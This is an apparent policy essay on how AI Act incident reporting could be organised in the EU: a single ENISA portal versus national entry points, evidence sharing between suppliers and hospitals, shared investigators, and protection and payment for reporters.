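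In 2025 the European Commission proposed that firms file incident reports through a single EU portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The portal would forward each report to the right national authorities. According to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*, the proposal covers the laws on cybersecurity, personal data, financial firms' digital resilience, critical entities and electronic identity. The Commission also planned to add rules for electricity and aviation. The proposal does not cover the AI Act and is in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

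Some prospective users of the portal wanted it to include AI. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked for this in February in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026). Luxembourg's regulator, which also supervises AI systems, made the same request in comments published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026).

The member states' alternative is national entry points plus an EU-level information page. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* says these entry points would take reports under "different EU laws" but does not name the laws, so the AI Act might still be among them. Nothing is final, because according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations were to begin only after the European Parliament had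 agreed its position. A provider preparing for December 2027 should plan to file its AI Act reports separately.

Even a portal that included AI would remove only some of the work. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the cybersecurity directive's reporting triggers, required contents and deadlines would stay the same. A German industry federation's *Digital fitness check* also criticises the differences between the laws behind the portal. The triage firm could enter its name and address once, but would still have to work out whether the incident counted under each law. Common definitions would save it more time than a common portal, though they would require changes to several laws.

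The portal could also send a report to the wrong place. Luxembourg's regulator, which has run a reporting platform, asked ENISA to plan for this. For AI incidents, one simple safeguard would be to count a report as on time if the firm filed it with the portal before the deadline, even if the portal then misdirected it. Central routing is possible in principle, since the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes many kinds of reports and passes them to the responsible agencies, such as the environmental and railway regulators.

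Funding is another weak point. The Netherlands' *Non paper on the Review of the Cyber Security Act* says that ENISA's many added tasks have put intense pressure on its resources, and calls for sustainable funding. If ENISA had to run a portal without enough staff, national authorities would probably have to correct its mistakes.

### What national authorities could lose

Opponents of the EU portal object to more than its cost. In a joint *Non paper* by France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, the six governments argue that it would add complexity and disturb the way they already handle reports. CENTR (2026), an association of the registries that run national internet domains such as .fr, makes three further objections:

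- a single portal would be an attractive target for attackers, and one error could affect everybody
- reporting through it could weaken the close contact between national authorities and the operators they supervise
- it would mainly help companies that report in several countries, many of them from outside the EU

CENTR's members already have contacts in their home countries, so they have more to lose from a central portal than a new AI firm does. CENTR's third objection also applies less to the AI Act. Under most of the laws CENTR discusses, a European company usually answers to the country where it is based, but an ordinary Article 73 report goes to the country where the incident happened. So a 15-person firm with hospital customers in five countries might have to deal with five authorities. A portal that found the right office in each country would save it more work than it would save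 a large company with lawyers in all five.

The concern about losing local knowledge is stronger. An authority that received only a summary from a central office would get little practice reading logs and might never learn that a particular hospital often reports late. Its officials would be less able to notice the central office's mistakes. It would also be a practical loss if a hospital had to send messages to a website instead of phoning someone it knows.

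A central system can leave most of the handling to local officials. Wei and Heim describe how information on pesticide incidents in the US passes up through local, state and national systems. They conclude that local or specialised systems are better at handling incidents of limited scope, while national and international ones concentrate on severe cases and lessons for a whole industry. For AI, a portal could send the complete report to the national authority and copy only fields such as the product, version and type of failure to a central team that looks for patterns.

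The International Atomic Energy Agency goes further and generally requires a country to have its own national reporting system before it joins the international one. This stops the central system from replacing local capacity. The same rule for AI would exclude many of the countries that most need help, so it would be better to admit them immediately, require each to have a national contact, and pay for that contact.

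### Getting evidence to the person who has to report

The law could set default terms for the supplier agreements that Article 25(4) requires. The supplier would keep each exchange with the model for, say, six months, where privacy law allows, and send the relevant ones within three working days of a request. A small firm would get these terms without negotiating for them. Hospitals would need a matching right against the provider.

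A supplier could comply with a loosely worded duty to share data by sending a million lines of raw logs to a firm with one engineer, who would then spend the reporting period looking for the relevant exchange. To keep that work from falling on the firm, the duty should require the supplier to identify the relevant entries and explain what they mean.

Companies in other fields have used vague rules and exemptions to avoid disclosure. When American regulators were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that defects existed and answered requests in misleading language, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. State laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from notification, so companies did not report thefts in which the key was also stolen. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

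A duty to hand over logs would still fail if the supplier had no logs, or was abroad and ignored the request. The authority would need the power to ask the supplier directly. It should not penalize a reporter for lacking evidence that the reporter had requested in time but never received.

Forms could also be tailored to what each reporter can know. The Food and Drug Administration has separate formats for different reporters within one system. For the triage tool, the hospital's form could cover the patient, the product's name and what the staff did. The provider's form could cover the version, settings and logs, and the model developer's could cover changes to the model. On each form, reporters could answer "I don't have this" if they said who probably did.

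The authority would then have to match two or three partial reports to one event, so the reports would need a shared incident number. A provider might also falsely claim not to have inconvenient evidence. Asking the provider who holds the evidence makes a false claim riskier, because the authority can check with the party the provider names.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest matching the amount of paperwork to the severity of the incident. This would reduce the work on minor cases, but the form should take into account what information the reporter can get. A hospital knows no more about a provider's software after a death than after a minor injury, so a longer form for serious incidents could require even more information that the hospital doesn't have.

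### Investigators and findings from elsewhere

Having an investigator who can take over the technical work is probably the most direct way to keep a hospital from having to do it. Both CSET and Wei and Heim look to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents but does not regulate companies. The board lets outside experts and affected parties take part, which gives them access to information about the accident and so a reason to cooperate. A shared AI investigation team could work similarly, with its own engineers and help from the hospital, the provider and the model's developer.

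The Board investigates transport accidents, whereas AI incidents happen in almost every sector. A small shared team would have to turn most cases away and would probably choose the severe or unusual ones. Fifty ordinary errors by a hiring tool could then be left to employers, even if they did more harm in total than one dramatic failure. To prevent this, the team would have to reserve some of its time for groups of similar minor incidents. Countries would also need to agree on an order of priority before their cases competed for the team's time.

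Authorities could also share findings, not just people. If French investigators found that an update had made the triage tool misread temperatures, a Latvian authority could warn hospitals at once instead of repeating the work. This benefit is inferred from the example, not documented for AI. As with borrowed evaluations, somebody in Latvia would still have to check that the findings apply to the version in local hospitals. A Latvian authority that always borrowed its findings would have less practice at that check and would contribute little when French officials were busy.

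Reviewing reports can be expensive even when many organisations share the results. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting system will cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. They think the benefits probably far exceed the costs. A reporting system for AI could be much smaller, but the estimate is a reason not to assume that a new portal will need few staff.

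### Protecting reporters and paying them

A provider that fears a lawsuit may say little and leave the hospital to prove that the software failed. Wei and Heim cite evidence that companies sometimes keep fewer documents because they expect lawyers to use them later. Legal protection for early reports could make the provider more willing to do its share of the work.

Aviation has the best-known example. NASA collects confidential reports from aviation staff on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration and removes the names. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator had NASA run a similar scheme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Companies that saw little benefit in joining stayed out despite the protection. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do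 as well as aviation, because developers compete fiercely and their staff rarely belong to unions, which help run some other aviation schemes.

A voluntary protected channel should therefore supplement the duty on providers, not replace it. Wei and Heim say that systems for learning and for punishment usually work better apart, because people won't confess to a body that may fine them. In a hospital, the most useful protection would probably cover a nurse who admits relying on a bad ranking, but it should not stop an injured patient from obtaining the logs.

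When some work has to move onto weaker parties, money can also compensate them. In the example of the 40 incidents, paying hospitals €40 an hour for all 2,000 hours would cost €80,000, or €2,000 per incident. If providers paid through a levy, hospitals would still do the work but would no longer bear its cost. Payment should depend on the hospital giving a complete account of what it could know, because paying by the hour would reward slow work. Paying for every report might encourage trivial ones. Some clinics would struggle even with the money, because they can't hire an extra administrator for just one week.

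Payments after an incident would also come too late for some costs. Bommasani and colleagues write that organisations have reporting costs only when an adverse event occurs, though they recognise elsewhere that reporters must be equipped to monitor for incidents. The cost of filling in the form does arise only after an incident, but a firm has to save its logs before it knows which ones it will need. Funding for small firms and public hospitals should therefore include a modest yearly sum for logging and for someone to answer messages, with a check that the logs exist. If the grant covered only the installation of logging software, a firm might switch it off to avoid paying for storage.
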